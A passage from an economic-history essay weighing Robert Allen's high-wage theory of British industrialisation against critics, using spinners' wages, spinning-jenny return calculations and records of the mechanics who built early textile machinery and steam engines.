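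The piece-rate argument also weakens Allen's claim that English labour was expensive, although it supports the view that English living standards were high. He explains that employers liked piece rates because output rose by more than pay. A bricklayer who lays a third more bricks for a quarter more money lives better, but his employer pays less for each brick laid.

Stephenson (2018), in *The Pay of Labourers and Unskilled Men on London Building Sites, 1650–1770*, argues for a larger correction to the lowest wages. She says that the "labourers" in the London series were semi-skilled and that unskilled men often earned little more than half the rate historians use. Her *Looking for work?* adds that builders worked far fewer days a year than historians had assumed, which would reduce Allen's estimates of annual earnings, since he assumes 250 days. Working fewer days lowered a family's income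 without making a day's labour cheaper for the employer.

Allen's own concession for labourers lowers his London ratio from 3 to about 2.5, and Stephenson's original range lowers it to between 2.1 and 2.4. With either correction, London remains far ahead of northern Italy, Delhi and Beijing. If the unskilled wage was little more than half the standard figure, the ratio falls to just over 1.5 and London's lead is much smaller, unless the foreign labourers were semi-skilled too. The corrections most weaken the comparison with London's nearer neighbours, because London's lead over them was already smaller.

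Paolo Malanima compares the cities of northern Italy with southern English towns instead of London, which he thought was growing too fast for a fair comparison. He concluded that Britain overtook Italy much later than Allen had found. Allen calls this special pleading, because the Italian cities had once been among the leading cities and Malanima's method hides their decline. That is a fair point about the history of cities, but smaller towns are a better guide to what a manufacturer outside London would have paid. The choice affects when Britain overtook Italy more than whether it did, since by Allen's figures the ratio for labourers in the southern towns was already twice the Italian one in 1700–60.

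### What hand spinners earned

The jenny and the water frame replaced hand spinning, which women and children did at home, rather than the work these men did. Spinners' earnings are therefore a better test of Allen's account, but they are harder to establish because merchants paid by the pound of yarn and seldom had reason to record how long the work took.

Allen's standard is a full-time spinner who made one pound of coarse yarn and earned 8 pence a day in the first two-thirds of the eighteenth century. He assumes that the typical woman worked 40 per cent of full time and so averaged 3.2 pence a day. He uses Craig Muldrew's estimates to argue that a full-time spinner earned a third as much as a northern building labourer in the early seventeenth century and two-thirds as much by 1750. Meanwhile, the number of spinners the wool trade needed rose from the equivalent of 18 per cent of women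 aged 25 to 59 in 1500 to 62 per cent in 1770. On this account, spinners had become scarce, and a machine that saved their time had become worth inventing.

Humphries and Benjamin Schneider tested this against several thousand records of what spinners earned and produced. They found low pay throughout and no rise that could explain the machines. Allen objected that they did not know how many hours the women had worked. Daily earnings in their sample for the 1750s ranged from 0.2 to 16 pence, and he attributed much of that spread to part-time work. Their average after 1730 is close to his estimate for a typical part-time spinner, so he counted it as support for his view.

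He also objected to their evidence on output, because much of it came from spinning schools, workhouses and charities. Pupils at the schools were still learning to spin, and parishes gave relief to women who could not support themselves. The charity spinners each spun between 1 and 3 pounds of yarn a week, while workers at the one commercial business in the sample each spun more than 10 pounds.

In their second reply, in *Losing the Thread*, Humphries and Schneider point out that this business, a workshop in Newbury, had also begun as a charity. It paid only about 2 pence a pound because the wool it spun was so poor. They regard workhouse spinners as an ordinary part of the trade. Blanket makers in Witney, Oxfordshire, sent wool to local poorhouses, and the man who managed the poor's spinning at Mortlake had to keep them working 12 hours a day in summer.

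Humphries and Schneider accept that many women spun part-time, but they don't believe that poor women regularly turned down paid work. They think a spinner more often worked long days when the merchant had wool to give out and found other work when he had none. Allen cites Eden's estimate that married women spun 2.5 pounds a week and single women 6, but Humphries and Schneider find in the archives that marital status made a difference of no more than 10 per cent.

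A payment of 3 pence could be a full day's pay for a badly paid woman or half a morning's pay for a well-paid one, so neither side can settle the dispute from earnings alone. Both looked for evidence of how much cotton a woman could spin in a day.

Richard Guest's 1823 history of the cotton trade puts the price of spinning a pound of cotton in 1760 at 9 pence. Allen divides this by the daily earnings of women servants, 8.275 pence, and gets 1.09 days per pound. His method assumes that spinners earned as much as servants, which Humphries and Schneider deny. They use another passage, where Guest writes that a weaver took 14 days to use up 12 pounds of yarn and needed three adults to keep him supplied. If half of these adults' work was spinning, each spinner made 0.57 pounds a day.

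Allen's second source is a United States government survey of 1899 that compared hand and machine production. Humphries and Schneider doubt that the investigators could still find anyone who had spun raw cotton by hand, and they note that some later American wheels were a third to a half more productive. They prefer Thomas Jefferson's plantation records. Jefferson made enslaved women spin under close supervision to find out how much they could produce, and his figure for cotton was half a pound for a day's work from sunrise to sunset.

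| Evidence | Used by | Cotton spun in a full day |
|---|---|---|
| Contemporary rule of thumb | Allen | 1 pound |
| Guest's price divided by a servant's wage | Allen | 0.92 pounds |
| American survey of 1899 | Allen | 0.87 pounds |
| Guest's account of supplying a weaver | Humphries and Schneider | 0.57 pounds |
| Jefferson's records | Humphries and Schneider | 0.5 pounds |

The lower figures look better founded, since they don't depend on an assumed wage or on memories recorded long after the trade had died out. But slow spinning does not make yarn cheap. The merchant pays 8 pence a pound whether a woman spins a pound a day and earns 8 pence or spins half a pound and earns 4. Humphries and Schneider make this point themselves, and it means that much of the dispute about hours has little bearing on the merchant's reason to mechanize. He would have wanted to reduce the piece rate. That rate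 also mattered to a spinner who bought her own jenny, because it determined how much she would earn from the extra yarn.

Account books are also better evidence because they record piece rates directly. For the second reply, Humphries and Schneider added 1,726 observations to their collection and analysed 2,187 piece rates. After allowing for the fibre, the worker and the type of source, they found no statistically significant trend. Their estimates by decade are highest in the 1710s. In the 1760s, when Hargreaves built the jenny, the rate was nearly 3 pence a pound lower than in the 1750s and about 4½ pence lower than in the 1770s. Differences in the fineness of the yarn, which the estimates leave out, may explain part of these swings. Even so, the estimates show no sign of a worsening shortage of spinners just before the invention.

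In 2013 Allen wrote that hand spinners could earn 12 pence a day in 1770, but he left a 12-pence figure out of the calculations in his 2018 reply. Humphries and Schneider think it came from a single remark by Arthur Young. In their regression, earnings from account books were about 37 per cent lower than those from outside commentators like Young for the same year, fibre and type of worker. Without the 12 pence, Allen's series for full-time earnings is flat from 1750 to 1779. He can still argue that the incentive to mechanise had existed since early in the century, but then wages cannot explain why three spinning machines appeared within about fifteen years of one another.

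Allen's strongest remaining answer is that almost all of this evidence concerns fibres other than cotton, and the machines first succeeded with cotton. Humphries and Schneider accept that cotton yarn, which was hard to spin, ran short in some regions at particular times. A shortage in Lancashire might hardly affect a national series based mostly on wool.

Low pay does not prove that spinners were plentiful, because employers may have held rates down. Humphries and Schneider (2019), in *Wages at the Wheel*, describe the Oakes family of Suffolk, whose network of spinners covered 60 miles. The Suffolk masters agreed on piece rates at an annual meeting, cut them when trade was slack and seldom raised them when it recovered. Allen thinks that employers normally competed for spinners, and cites Witney, where 60 to 80 blanket makers hired women from the surrounding villages. Humphries and Schneider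 reply that the Witney masters had a chartered company from 1711, which opposed wage increases for journeymen and could have done the same for spinners. Where employers held rates down, a shortage of spinners would have left looms idle and made merchants travel farther, but would have had little effect on the rate. That weakens the piece-rate evidence against Allen, but it also means that any pressure to invent would not have come from wages.

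Humphries and Schneider suggest that the motive was instead to make children more productive. When a museum tested early jennies in the 1970s, adults found them very uncomfortable to use. An early observer had noticed that children between nine and twelve handled them easily. Allen replies that employers have less to gain from saving labour when it is cheap. He adds that the jenny replaced women at wheels with women at machines, and that the mule later replaced women with men. Both sides infer the motive from who worked the machines and what they earned. Wage records can show whether an inventor stood to gain, but not what he was trying to do. Hargreaves could have built the same machine because spinners were expensive, because yarn was scarce, or because he wanted to put children to work.

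### Did better-paid workers produce more?

Allen's account also requires spinners to have cost more in England than abroad. In the 1780s Young recorded that a woman who spun for a full day earned 6.25 pence in England and 9 sous in France. In silver, the English wage was 38 per cent higher, and Allen puts the difference at about a third after allowing for prices. For 1833, he compares women in British cotton mills with women in French industry and finds a gap of nearly half. By then the British had been spinning by machine for half a century, so the later gap could be a result of mechanization and is weak evidence about its cause.

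Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda would attribute such gaps to better-fed and more productive workers, whose unit labour cost may have been no higher than in France. Allen's own evidence on heights fits this objection well. The study he prefers puts working-class Englishmen at an average of 172 centimetres in the eighteenth century, while French soldiers averaged less than 164 in the 1780s and 1790s. An older study puts the English at only 165 to 167, which would leave a much smaller difference. Allen uses heights to show that English children shared in the country's high wages, and concludes that they grew into strong and skilled adults. Kelly and his co-authors could fairly answer that employers were willing to pay them more because of that strength and skill.

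If Kelly and his co-authors are also right that highly skilled labour was cheaper in England than in France, "high-wage" describes only part of the English workforce. English employers would have paid more than French ones for labourers but less for the mechanics who could build machines to replace them. Allen's estimate of capital costs uses builders' wages to price the labour that goes into equipment, so it would miss an English cost advantage confined to clockmakers or millwrights. The incentive to mechanize could then have been larger than his ratio suggests.

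The productivity objection is most convincing for heavy work such as digging and threshing. Spinning depends more on dexterity and practice, and a taller woman would not necessarily spin faster. Allen notes that French sources also give the rule of a pound of yarn a day. If spinners in both countries did produce that much, Young's figures imply that yarn cost over a third more per pound in England, and the objection fails for the work that the jenny replaced. If English women spun over a third more in a day than French women, the yarn cost about the same in both countries. As Humphries and Schneider point out, the comparison requires records of actual payments to French spinners. Young's estimates are a poor substitute, because writers like him put English spinners' pay well above what the account books show.

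## Did the machines pay? Cost reconstructions from the jenny to the power loom

Allen worked out his argument in most detail for the spinning jenny, the first machine to spin cotton on a large scale. A woman at a spinning wheel drew out one thread by hand while the wheel twisted it. On the jenny, one wheel turned a row of spindles, and a sliding bar with clamps drew out all the threads together. In *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature*, Allen (2007) asked what return a woman would have earned from buying a jenny to use at home.

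### The jenny as an investment

The buyer pays for the jenny once. Each year afterwards she saves some days of work and pays for repairs. Her rate of return is the interest rate r at which those yearly savings are worth exactly what the jenny cost:

J = Σ (wΔL − m) / (1 + r)^t, summed over the years t = 1 to n

Here J is the price of the jenny, w is a spinner's wage for a full day, ΔL is the number of days saved in a year, m is the yearly upkeep and n is the life of the machine in years. The days saved are

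ΔL = YD(1 − 1/P)

where Y is the number of days a year on which she spins, D is the share of each day she spends on it, and P is the yarn she makes in an hour on the jenny divided by what she makes on the wheel.

For England, Allen found prices only for large workshop jennies, which cost 140 shillings in the late 1780s. He priced the 24-spindle cottage version at half that, 70 shillings or 840 pence. He had no eighteenth-century figures for upkeep, so he used 10 per cent of the price, a rate taken from the Ambar Charkha, a hand-operated spinning machine that Indian planners promoted in the 1950s. Evidence from the same machine supported his assumption that a jenny lasted ten years.

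In Allen's calculation, a spinner works 250 days a year for 40 per cent of each day, the equivalent of 100 full days. The jenny triples her output per hour, so she can do the same work in 33 days and save 67. At Arthur Young's wage of 6.25 pence a day, that saves 417 pence a year, or 333 pence after upkeep. If the jenny costs 840 pence and lasts ten years, the return is 38 per cent a year.

In France the jenny cost 2,800 sous and a spinner earned 9 sous a day. The same 67 days of work were worth 600 sous a year, and upkeep took 280. The remaining 320 barely repaid the price over ten years, a return of 2.5 per cent a year. Allen calculated a loss of 5.2 per cent a year for India, but he had no Indian figures for the price of a jenny or for women's wages, so he estimated the price from a general comparison of capital costs and assumed that women earned half as much as men. Other investments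 of the time paid about 15 per cent, so on these figures only the English spinner had a good reason to buy a jenny.

Allen uses the same hours and the same gain in output everywhere, so the returns differ only because of the jenny's price in days' wages, which was 134 in England, 311 in France and, on his Indian assumptions, about 384.

The jenny's high price in France explains more of this gap than the low French wage does. By Young's figures, a penny was worth 2 sous, so the English jenny cost the equivalent of 1,680 sous, against 2,800 in France. A French spinner would have earned a return of about 22 per cent if she had paid the English price, but only about 15 per cent if she had earned the English wage and paid the French price. If the jenny cost more in France because few French craftsmen could make one, the calculation supports the skill-supply account too, although such a shortage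 is unlikely for a machine that any competent carpenter could build.

Allen's assumption that the jenny tripled output is also uncertain. In a 1780 petition, women said they had been earning 8 to 10 shillings a week on 24-spindle jennies. Full-time spinners at the wheel made 4 or 5 shillings, or about 3 on a lower estimate, so the gain could be anything from double to just over triple. Allen therefore tried nine combinations of productivity and hours. The English return ranged from 12 to 59 per cent and was below 15 per cent in only one case. The French return reached 15 per cent in only one case and was negative in four. The English result does not depend on Young's disputed wage, since in the central case the return stays above 15 per cent as long as a full day's spinning earned at least about 3.8 pence.

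### If the spinner keeps working

Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese (2011), in *The Spinning Jenny and the Industrial Revolution*, accepted all of Allen's prices and wages but questioned his assumption about how the spinner used the 67 days the jenny saved her. Allen assumed that she made the same 100 pounds of yarn as before and then stopped. This leaves the jenny idle for most of the year, although she could use it herself, hire someone to work it or rent it out.

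They assumed instead that she kept spinning for 100 days and made 300 pounds. The extra 200 pounds would have taken her 200 days at the wheel, so she gains 200 days' pay rather than the 67 Allen credited her with. In France her yearly gain rises from 600 sous to 1,800, while the price and upkeep of the jenny stay the same. The return becomes 53.5 per cent in France and 138.8 per cent in England.

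Allen assumes that output stays fixed, which keeps the maximum return on any machine low, because a woman who spends 100 days a year spinning cannot save more than 100 days. Even a jenny that spun the yarn instantly would have given a French buyer a return of only about 18 per cent.

If a spinner's time is valued at the wage she earned at the wheel, the return on a jenny reaches 15 per cent at about 60 pounds of yarn a year in England and about 140 pounds in France. An English spinner could therefore have cut her output by two-fifths and still earned that return, while a French spinner would have had to raise hers by two-fifths to earn it.

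In his reply, *The Spinning Jenny* (2011), Allen at first defended fixed output by arguing that spinners worked only as long as they needed to reach a target level of consumption. Pseudoerasmus notes that the supporting evidence concerned British households, so Allen had to assume that French spinners had similar preferences. Humphries and Schneider doubt that poor women behaved this way. The argument is also hard to reconcile with Allen's 2007 paper, in which he wrote that spinners bought jennies "to increase their production and thus their earnings". British imports of raw cotton rose from about 3 million pounds a year in the 1750s to 18 million in 1786, so total spinning certainly increased, though part of the increase came from new spinners and new machines. By 2018 Allen had accepted that his critics' scenario was more realistic.

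Their figures probably overstate what a buyer could earn over ten years. They value the extra yarn at the cost of spinning it by hand. That is reasonable for the first few buyers, but not once jennies are common and yarn gets cheaper. The women who petitioned in 1780 were already struggling to compete with bigger jennies in workshops, and by 1790 the workshops had replaced the cottage machines. In France, though, hardly anyone owned a jenny, so falling yarn prices cannot explain why potential early buyers held back.

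### Carding and reeling

Allen's second defence was stronger. Workers had to clean cotton and card it, combing the fibres into a loose strand, before spinning it, and they had to reel the yarn afterwards. The jenny did not speed up these tasks. Allen rebuilt his model to include them, let the spinner keep working, and again found that the jenny paid in England but not in France.

The result depends on how much of the labour in a pound of yarn went into spinning. Allen later checked his figures against the prices Richard Guest gave for 1760 and the United States government's 1899 survey. Both sources describe coarse yarn of about the same thickness.

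| Days of work per pound of cotton yarn | Guest, 1760 | Allen's model | US survey, 1899 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | included in carding | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Carding | 1.09 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Spinning | 1.09 | 1.00 | 1.15 |
| Reeling | not listed separately | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Total | 2.18 | 2.07 | 2.07 |

The totals agree closely, but Humphries and Schneider dispute Allen's use of both sources. Their reading of Guest implies a total of 3.5 days a pound.

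The jenny calculation depends more on spinning's share of the work than on the total, and the evidence for that share is better. Guest put spinning at 9 pence a pound and cleaning and carding together at another 9. Humphries and Schneider also divide the labour equally, but they assume this split rather than measure it.

A simple version of Allen's argument shows how much difference the other tasks make. If the jenny cuts spinning from 1 day a pound to a third of a day and the other tasks take as long as before, a pound of yarn takes 1.4 days instead of 2.07. A woman with 100 days a year for all the tasks then raises her output from 48 pounds to 71, which is about one and a half times as much rather than three times. The English return is then about 22 per cent, and the French buyer never gets her money back.

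This result also depends on hours worked. Suppose the household, perhaps with several people working, still does 100 days of spinning at the wheel and 107 days of carding and other work. With the jenny, the same 207 days produce 148 pounds of yarn, and the French return rises to about 17 per cent. The last two rows below are illustrations that apply the same formula to Allen's labour needs; neither side published these figures.

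| What happens after the purchase | Return in England | Return in France |
|---|---|---|
| Spins the same 100 pounds in fewer days | 38% | 2.5% |
| Spins for 100 days and makes 300 pounds | 139% | 54% |
| Divides 100 days among all the tasks | about 22% | about −10% |
| Household spends 207 days on all the tasks | about 63% | about 17% |

A woman who received her cotton already carded would have been in the position Gragnolati and his co-authors describe. Guest's separate prices suggest that people could at least divide the work this way. Carding was also getting faster in Lancashire, where Hargreaves had built several simple devices for it before he turned to spinning.

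The English spinner does well in every row, so Allen's explanation of why jennies spread quickly in England is secure unless his figures are badly wrong. His explanation of why the French refused them is much less secure, because whether a French buyer gains or loses depends on how long she worked and who did the carding, and there is little direct evidence about either.

### Whether there was enough yarn to sell

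A woman could also work more only if someone would buy the yarn. *The Spinning Jenny and the Guillotine*, a later paper by Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese, argues that this explains the French case. Because the jenny had a fixed cost, it paid only above a certain level of sales, which the average English spinner reached and the average French spinner did not. On this account, swapping the demand for their yarn would have reversed the two countries' industrial fortunes, but swapping their wages and machine prices would have changed nothing.

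They measure sales by imports of raw cotton per head, which were at least three times as high in England as in France in almost every year they could compare. They attribute the difference to incomes. About 51 per cent of people in England in 1759 earned more than a respectable subsistence, against 22 per cent in France in 1788, so a larger share of the English could afford cotton.

This would fit the thresholds of 60 and 140 pounds very well, but imports per head are a poor measure of how much each spinner sold, because they are comparable only if the same share of the population spun cotton in both countries. In 1786 Britain imported 18 million pounds of raw cotton and France 11 million, a much smaller difference than three to one. France's figure per head is so low because it had far more people. If a smaller share of them spun cotton, each spinner could have had about as much work as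 an English one. Settling this would require knowing how many cotton spinners France had.

The argument also treats high wages as a source of demand for cotton, whereas in Allen's calculation they matter because they make labour expensive to the person deciding whether to buy a machine. An English labourer's wage could therefore have encouraged mechanization even if he was so productive that his employer found him cheap.

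### The water frame, coke, steam and the power loom

Like the jenny, Arkwright's water frame saved spinning labour, but its owner needed a mill to house it. It was also far more expensive to develop. Jedediah Strutt, one of Arkwright's backers, claimed in 1774 that the project had cost £13,000, while Allen thinks developing the jenny can hardly have cost more than £500. Spending that much on the water frame made sense only if the backers expected many mills.

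Cheap coal did little to power these mills, since water still supplied about 70 per cent of British industrial power in 1800 and coal only about 20. The price of coal did not affect the running costs of machinery in a mill on a good stream. Coal may have made the metal parts cheaper, and it mattered a lot once owners wanted to build mills away from rivers. But France had rivers too, so Allen has to explain why the first cotton mills were British mainly by wages and the cost of capital.

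In coke smelting, by contrast, wages hardly mattered, because ironmasters were replacing one fuel with another. The Burgundy ironworks had English engineers but expensive coal, and its failure is good evidence that fuel prices decided where coke was profitable. The British history fits this explanation less neatly. Abraham Darby smelted iron with coke in Shropshire in 1709, but most British ironmasters kept to charcoal for roughly forty more years. Darby clearly thought the method worth developing long before it was profitable for the industry as a whole.

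The price of coal mattered most for the earliest steam engines. Pumping engines improved so much that an owner in 1847 could pay nearly fifteen times the 1727 price for coal and spend no more on fuel for the same work. Allen's explanation is therefore convincing for the early engines, which drained mines where coal cost almost nothing. But by the 1840s a French or German manufacturer needed only moderately cheap coal. The calculation leaves out the costs of buying and maintaining the engine, both of which depended on the local mechanics.

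Allen argues that the wages of handloom weavers, compared with the cost of machinery, drove the improvement of the power loom after Cartwright's first attempts. But he agrees with Humphries and Schneider that part of the saving came from replacing well-paid men with badly paid women. A manufacturer could gain from this substitution even if the loom saved no time.

The gap between men's and women's pay was about the same in France. Allen puts average weekly earnings in British cotton mills in 1833 at 210 pence for men and 97 for women, or 46 per cent as much. In French industry at about the same time, men earned 2.13 francs a day and women 1 franc, or 47 per cent as much. Mill wages are only a rough guide to what handloom weavers earned, but on this evidence a French manufacturer could cut his wage bill by about the same proportion as a British one. The British advantage would then have to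 come from the higher level of all wages relative to the price of machinery, or from better machines.

### From buying a machine to inventing one

Allen argues that nobody outside England had a reason to develop the jenny because nobody there would use it. His evidence on adoption, however, is a poor guide to what Hargreaves could have known. The prices and wages come from the late 1780s, more than twenty years after the invention, and the output comes from a 24-spindle machine that others had already improved, while the first jennies had 12 spindles. Before he built one, Hargreaves could not have known whether it would double a spinner's output, triple it or never work properly.

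The low cost of development weakens the argument further. In Allen's original calculation, an English buyer gained 333 pence a year after upkeep. Paying off the jenny at 15 per cent over ten years would take 167 pence of that each year and leave her about 165, so 730 owners would together gain £500 in one year. In France, about 250 owners would have gained as much, on his critics' assumption that the spinner kept working. The French market was therefore easily large enough to justify inventing the jenny if the critics are right about French spinners, but no number of owners would have been enough if Allen is right.

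These gains went to the users, and an inventor had to find a way to collect a share. Hargreaves largely failed. Mobs destroyed his machines, and when he tried to enforce his patent in 1770, his attorney advised him that he would lose because he had already sold jennies in Lancashire. Allen replies that usefulness can motivate an inventor who expects no fortune, and gives the example of Crompton, who did not patent the mule. That is reasonable, but it weakens the link between profit and invention that the theory depends on.

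People also invented machines that did not pay. Allen mentions Jacques de Vaucanson's automatic loom and Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot's steam tractor, which the French government financed but nobody used commercially. He takes them as a sign of what would have happened to a French jenny. They also show that French inventors could produce advanced machinery without the right factor prices, at least when the state paid.

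In the 1740s John Wyatt and Lewis Paul tried to spin cotton with rollers in England, using the method that Arkwright later made work. They reportedly spent £50,000 to £60,000, apparently four times as much as Arkwright, but could not build a machine that worked well enough to sell. Their reasons to save labour were similar to his, and if Crafts is right that even the jenny would have been profitable in England from about 1650, the incentive already existed.

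Reconstructions of profit are relevant to how a machine developed after it came into use. In the 1770s English makers changed the position of the jenny's wheel, replaced its treadle and added a roller that made room for more spindles. By the 1780s the standard workshop jenny had 80 spindles. Most of these changes came from people who already made or used jennies, and France had few such people. Crompton then combined the jenny with Arkwright's rollers to make the mule. An early difference in adoption between the two countries could thus have led to a much larger difference in technology, even if wages had little to do with the original invention.

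### What inventors were trying to do

Patents are the largest collection of inventors' stated aims. MacLeod found that only about a fifth of patented inventions could count as labour-saving, which is evidence against the idea that most inventors were thinking about wages. But patents may understate this motive, because an inventor whose neighbours might break his machines had good reason to describe them as improving the cloth. Patent records also omit the mule and nearly all the improvements to the jenny, because nobody patented them.

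The textile historian John Styles thinks the jenny answered a demand for more or better yarn, and the history of weaving gives this some support. John Kay's fly-shuttle let one man weave wide cloth that had previously taken two. Edward Baines (1835), in *Edward Baines on the Mechanization of Spinning*, wrote that cotton weavers made little use of it until 1760, when Kay's son Robert added a device for changing between shuttles of different colours. If weavers then worked faster, they needed more yarn, and according to Guest it already took three adults to keep one weaver supplied. Hargreaves, who built the jenny around 1764, was himself a handloom weaver, and a weaver who ran out of yarn lost earnings whatever the spinners were paid.

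Allen allows for this in his 2007 paper. He suggests that growing cotton consumption after 1750 may have encouraged invention by enlarging the market, and that the Dutch, who also paid high wages, did not invent the jenny because they had no cotton industry. But a large market was clearly not enough, since Bengal spun about 85 million pounds of cotton a year by hand when Britain imported about 3 million. A yarn shortage in Lancashire fits the date of the jenny better than spinners' piece rates do, because piece rates did not rise steadily beforehand. To explain why the jenny was invented in Lancashire rather than Normandy, one would also have to show that French weavers were not waiting for yarn.

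## Workshop and biographical records: who made the machines work

Most of the machines that followed the jenny were harder to make. Watt, Arkwright and Crompton each relied at some stage on other craftsmen to turn a promising design into a machine worth buying. Biographies, letters and business records document some of that work.

### A sample of 759 mechanics and engineers

Meisenzahl and Mokyr collected biographical details of 759 people, born between 1660 and 1830, who had improved a technology, however slightly. They began with dictionaries of engineers and inventors and added names from histories of particular industries. In principle a patent was enough to qualify someone, but they excluded most patentees because most had left no other trace. They also excluded people who had only run or financed a business. The only woman among the 759 is Eleanor Coade, who invented a way of making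 artificial stone.

The education of about three-fifths of the sample is known. Two-thirds of that group had served an apprenticeship and about a quarter had attended university. The law requiring apprenticeship lapsed in 1814, but the proportion of apprentices was about the same among people born after 1800, so people evidently still found the training worth having.

Patents mattered less than one might expect. They were expensive, judges often sided with challengers, and 40 per cent of the sample never took one out. Some people relied on secrecy instead, including Titus Salt, who worked out how to use alpaca wool and became the richest man in Bradford. Others relied on their reputation. John Smeaton, the leading civil engineer of his day, took out only one patent despite his many inventions, but clients competed for his advice. Of the people whose livelihood Meisenzahl and Mokyr could trace,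 64 per cent worked for themselves throughout their careers. A self-employed mechanic earned his living by solving whatever problems customers brought him. These didn't have to involve saving labour, although they may still have arisen from the wages the customers paid.

Textiles look different from the other fields:

| Field | People | Education unknown | Never patented | Published or joined a learned or professional society |
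|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textiles | 193 | 80% | 19% | 9% |
| Instruments | 90.5 | 24% | 65% | 74% |
| Roads, railways and canals | 89.5 | 22% | 56% | 71% |
| Iron and other metals | 51 | 31% | 29% | 43% |
| Other engineering | 148 | 30% | 39% | 75% |
| Whole sample | 759 | 41% | 40% | 52% |

(The halves are people who worked in two fields.)

Meisenzahl and Mokyr conclude that textiles, on which Allen relies heavily, are a misleading guide to the rest of the economy. They may be right, but cotton mechanized first and fastest, and they think education of any kind mattered least there. Arkwright had been a wigmaker and Cartwright a clergyman. Henry Houldsworth, who invented a gear for the power loom, had trained as a grocer. These biographies give little reason to think that the inventors of cotton machinery were unusually skilled, though the people who built it for them may have been.

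The sample covers only Britain, so it cannot show that British mechanics were better or more numerous than French ones. It also includes only people who invented something, which leaves out many of the people who matter most to the argument, the implementers who built and repaired machines. Meisenzahl and Mokyr warn that the people they could trace may not be typical. As a partial check, they compared 72 famous names with the whole sample. In both groups, about two-thirds of those whose education is known had been apprentices, so fame seems to have made little difference to how people trained. The figures for publishing and societies are less reliable, because publishing an article was one way of getting into the records.

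Mokyr (2021), in *‘The Holy Land of Industrialism’*, argues that British skill was unusually flexible, using a separate list of 937 innovators compiled by the historian Anton Howes. More than a quarter of the innovators had trained as millwrights, mechanics or something similar, and a third invented things in fields quite different from the one they had trained in. Mokyr takes this to mean that a good mechanic could work in any field. It could also mean that specialized training was not very important for inventing, at least for a large minority.

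### How three machines came to work

The piston of a steam engine has to fit closely in its cylinder, or steam escapes past it. Watt had trained as an instrument maker and could make intricate small parts, but nobody in Scotland could make him a large, accurate cylinder. Boulton tempted him to Birmingham by promising craftsmen who surpassed others in accuracy as much as a mathematical instrument maker surpasses a blacksmith. Kelly and colleagues point out that this was optimistic, because Watt still complained of "villainous bad workmanship" after he arrived in 1774. Wilkinson's accurate boring solved the cylinder problem.

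Watchmakers could help with the engine's valve gear, but founders and forge workers had to cast and shape the frames and large gears. Employees such as William Murdoch and John Southern improved the engine further. Southern also devised a diagram for measuring how much work it did in each cycle. The engine ran too unevenly to drive spinning machines until 1788, when Watt added a governor, a pair of rotating balls that regulated its speed. Workmen riveted the boiler together from small iron plates, and users were still plugging its leaks with oatmeal or dung well into the nineteenth century.

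It is hard to believe that Watt lacked only customers, since British mines needed draining throughout the years he was stuck in Scotland. But in Birmingham he gained a large, established firm as well as its craftsmen, so better workmanship was not the only reason for the improvement after 1774.

Arkwright's frame needed gears to keep its pairs of rollers turning at different speeds in fixed proportion. He worked with a watchmaker called John Kay (not the inventor of the fly-shuttle). They approached Peter Atherton, an instrument maker in Warrington, who lent them a smith and a watch-tool maker to make the heavier parts while Kay made the clockwork. In the mills the brass gears soon wore out. Makers changed to cast iron, and the work passed to iron founders and makers of large clocks, who were used to heavy lathes and gear cutting. Specialized machine-building firms grew up later.

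Insurers used the same terms. A 1799 policy covered one textile mill for £2,950, including £950 for "clockmaker's work" (the machinery) and £350 for "millwright's work" (the power source). From the 1770s, employers advertised in newspapers for smiths, watchmakers and toolmakers. The historian Gillian Cookson, however, thinks clockmakers' central role in cutting gears for textile machinery ended before 1800.

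Neither explanation easily accounts for Wyatt and Paul's failure with rollers in the 1740s, because England already had both clockmakers and a reason to save labour. Perhaps the craftsmen had improved by Arkwright's time, or perhaps he found better ones.

Crompton's only knowledge of mechanics was self-taught. He spent at least six years getting the rollers, spindles and moving carriage of his mule to work together, and the machine he built was small and wooden, with 20 to 30 spindles. Henry Stones, a mechanic from Horwich in Lancashire, improved it and built a larger version in iron. Owners then ran mules by water power, and within a few years a mule could drive 400 spindles. John Kennedy, a Manchester cotton spinner, adapted the mule to make finer yarn and never patented his changes.

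Large spinning mules needed highly skilled operators, who could bargain hard over pay. Their bargaining reputedly prompted Richard Roberts, one of the best mechanics of his generation, to develop a self-acting mule that did much of their work automatically. Expensive labour gave employers a reason to want that machine, but they still had to find someone like Roberts to make it.

### French lathes and French steel

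French inventors could design the tools that British machine makers came to depend on. *Vaucanson's Lathe*, from Grace's Guide, describes an all-metal lathe that Jacques de Vaucanson built in 1751. On most lathes of the time, the worker held the cutting tool by hand, but on Vaucanson's, a carriage running along metal bars guided it. David Wilkinson in America and Henry Maudslay in London made comparable devices about forty years later.

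In 1795 another Frenchman, Senot, made a lathe for cutting regular screw threads, with interchangeable gears that changed the thread spacing. The Science Museum Group's *Henry Maudslay's original screw-cutting lathe, c.1800* describes a machine from a few years later that worked on much the same principle.

Senot's lathe is in the Musée des arts et métiers in Paris, and *Screw-cutting lathe*, Alexandrian's description of it for the museum, gives his first name as François. Mokyr is therefore mistaken in writing that nobody ever built the machine and that historians don't know Senot's first name. *Senot's Lathe*, from Grace's Guide, describes it as the earliest large all-metal lathe of its type known to survive. So at least one French workshop could build precision machinery as early as anyone in Britain.

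Maudslay went on to build a prosperous business and train some of the best engineers of the following generation, whereas Senot disappeared from the record. Vaucanson's lathe could only turn metre-long rolls for pressing a wavy pattern into silk, and it shows so little wear that it was probably not used for long.

Mokyr and his co-authors argue that such designs went no further in France because it lacked mechanics who could develop them, but a lack of customers would have had the same effect. Manchester became the world centre of machine-tool making in the 1820s because its textile-machinery builders had huge numbers of cast-iron parts to shape, and French toolmakers had no market of that size.

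Steel is better evidence of a shortage of skill, because France clearly had demand for it. The French governments that paid for the failed attempts to copy Huntsman saw their dependence on imported British files as a strategic weakness. The problem was older than Huntsman's crucible process. Mokyr cites the historian J. R. Harris's finding that Britain made the best files in Europe by 1700. Since mechanics shaped most machine parts with files, bad steel made work harder in every other trade.

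### What working with coal taught

Harris, who spent much of his career studying how technology passed between Britain and France, argued in *Essays in Industry and Technology in the Eighteenth Century: England and France* that the growing use of coal was basic to British industrial leadership. Workers might have to keep a furnace at a high, even temperature for several days, using coal that varies greatly in composition and the ash it leaves. Harris called their tacit knowledge of the local coal "unanalysable pieces of expertise".

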